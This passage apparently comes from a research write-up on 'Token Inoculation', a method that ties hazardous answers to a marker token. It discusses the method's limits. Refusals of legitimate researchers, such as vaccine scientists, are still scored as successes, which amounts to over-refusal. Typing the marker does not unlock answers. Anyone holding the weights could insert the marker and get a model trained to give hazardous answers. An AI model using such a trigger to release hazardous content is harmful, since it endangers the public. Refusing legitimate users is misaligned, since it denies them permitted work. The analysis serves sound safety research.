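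Token Inoculation can't avoid the errors that arise when legitimate and malicious users send identical requests. The tests count every refusal of a hazardous question as a success, even though a vaccine researcher might have good reason to ask it. A provider could in principle insert the marker for vetted users, which would make the method a form of trusted access. Users can't unlock hazardous answers by typing the marker into a question, which slightly raised the refusal rate on hazardous questions, from 86.3% to 88.8%. But someone with a copy of the weights could put the marker where the provider would, and would then have a model with extra training in giving hazardous answers. The method is therefore suitable only for models whose weights stay on the company's own servers.
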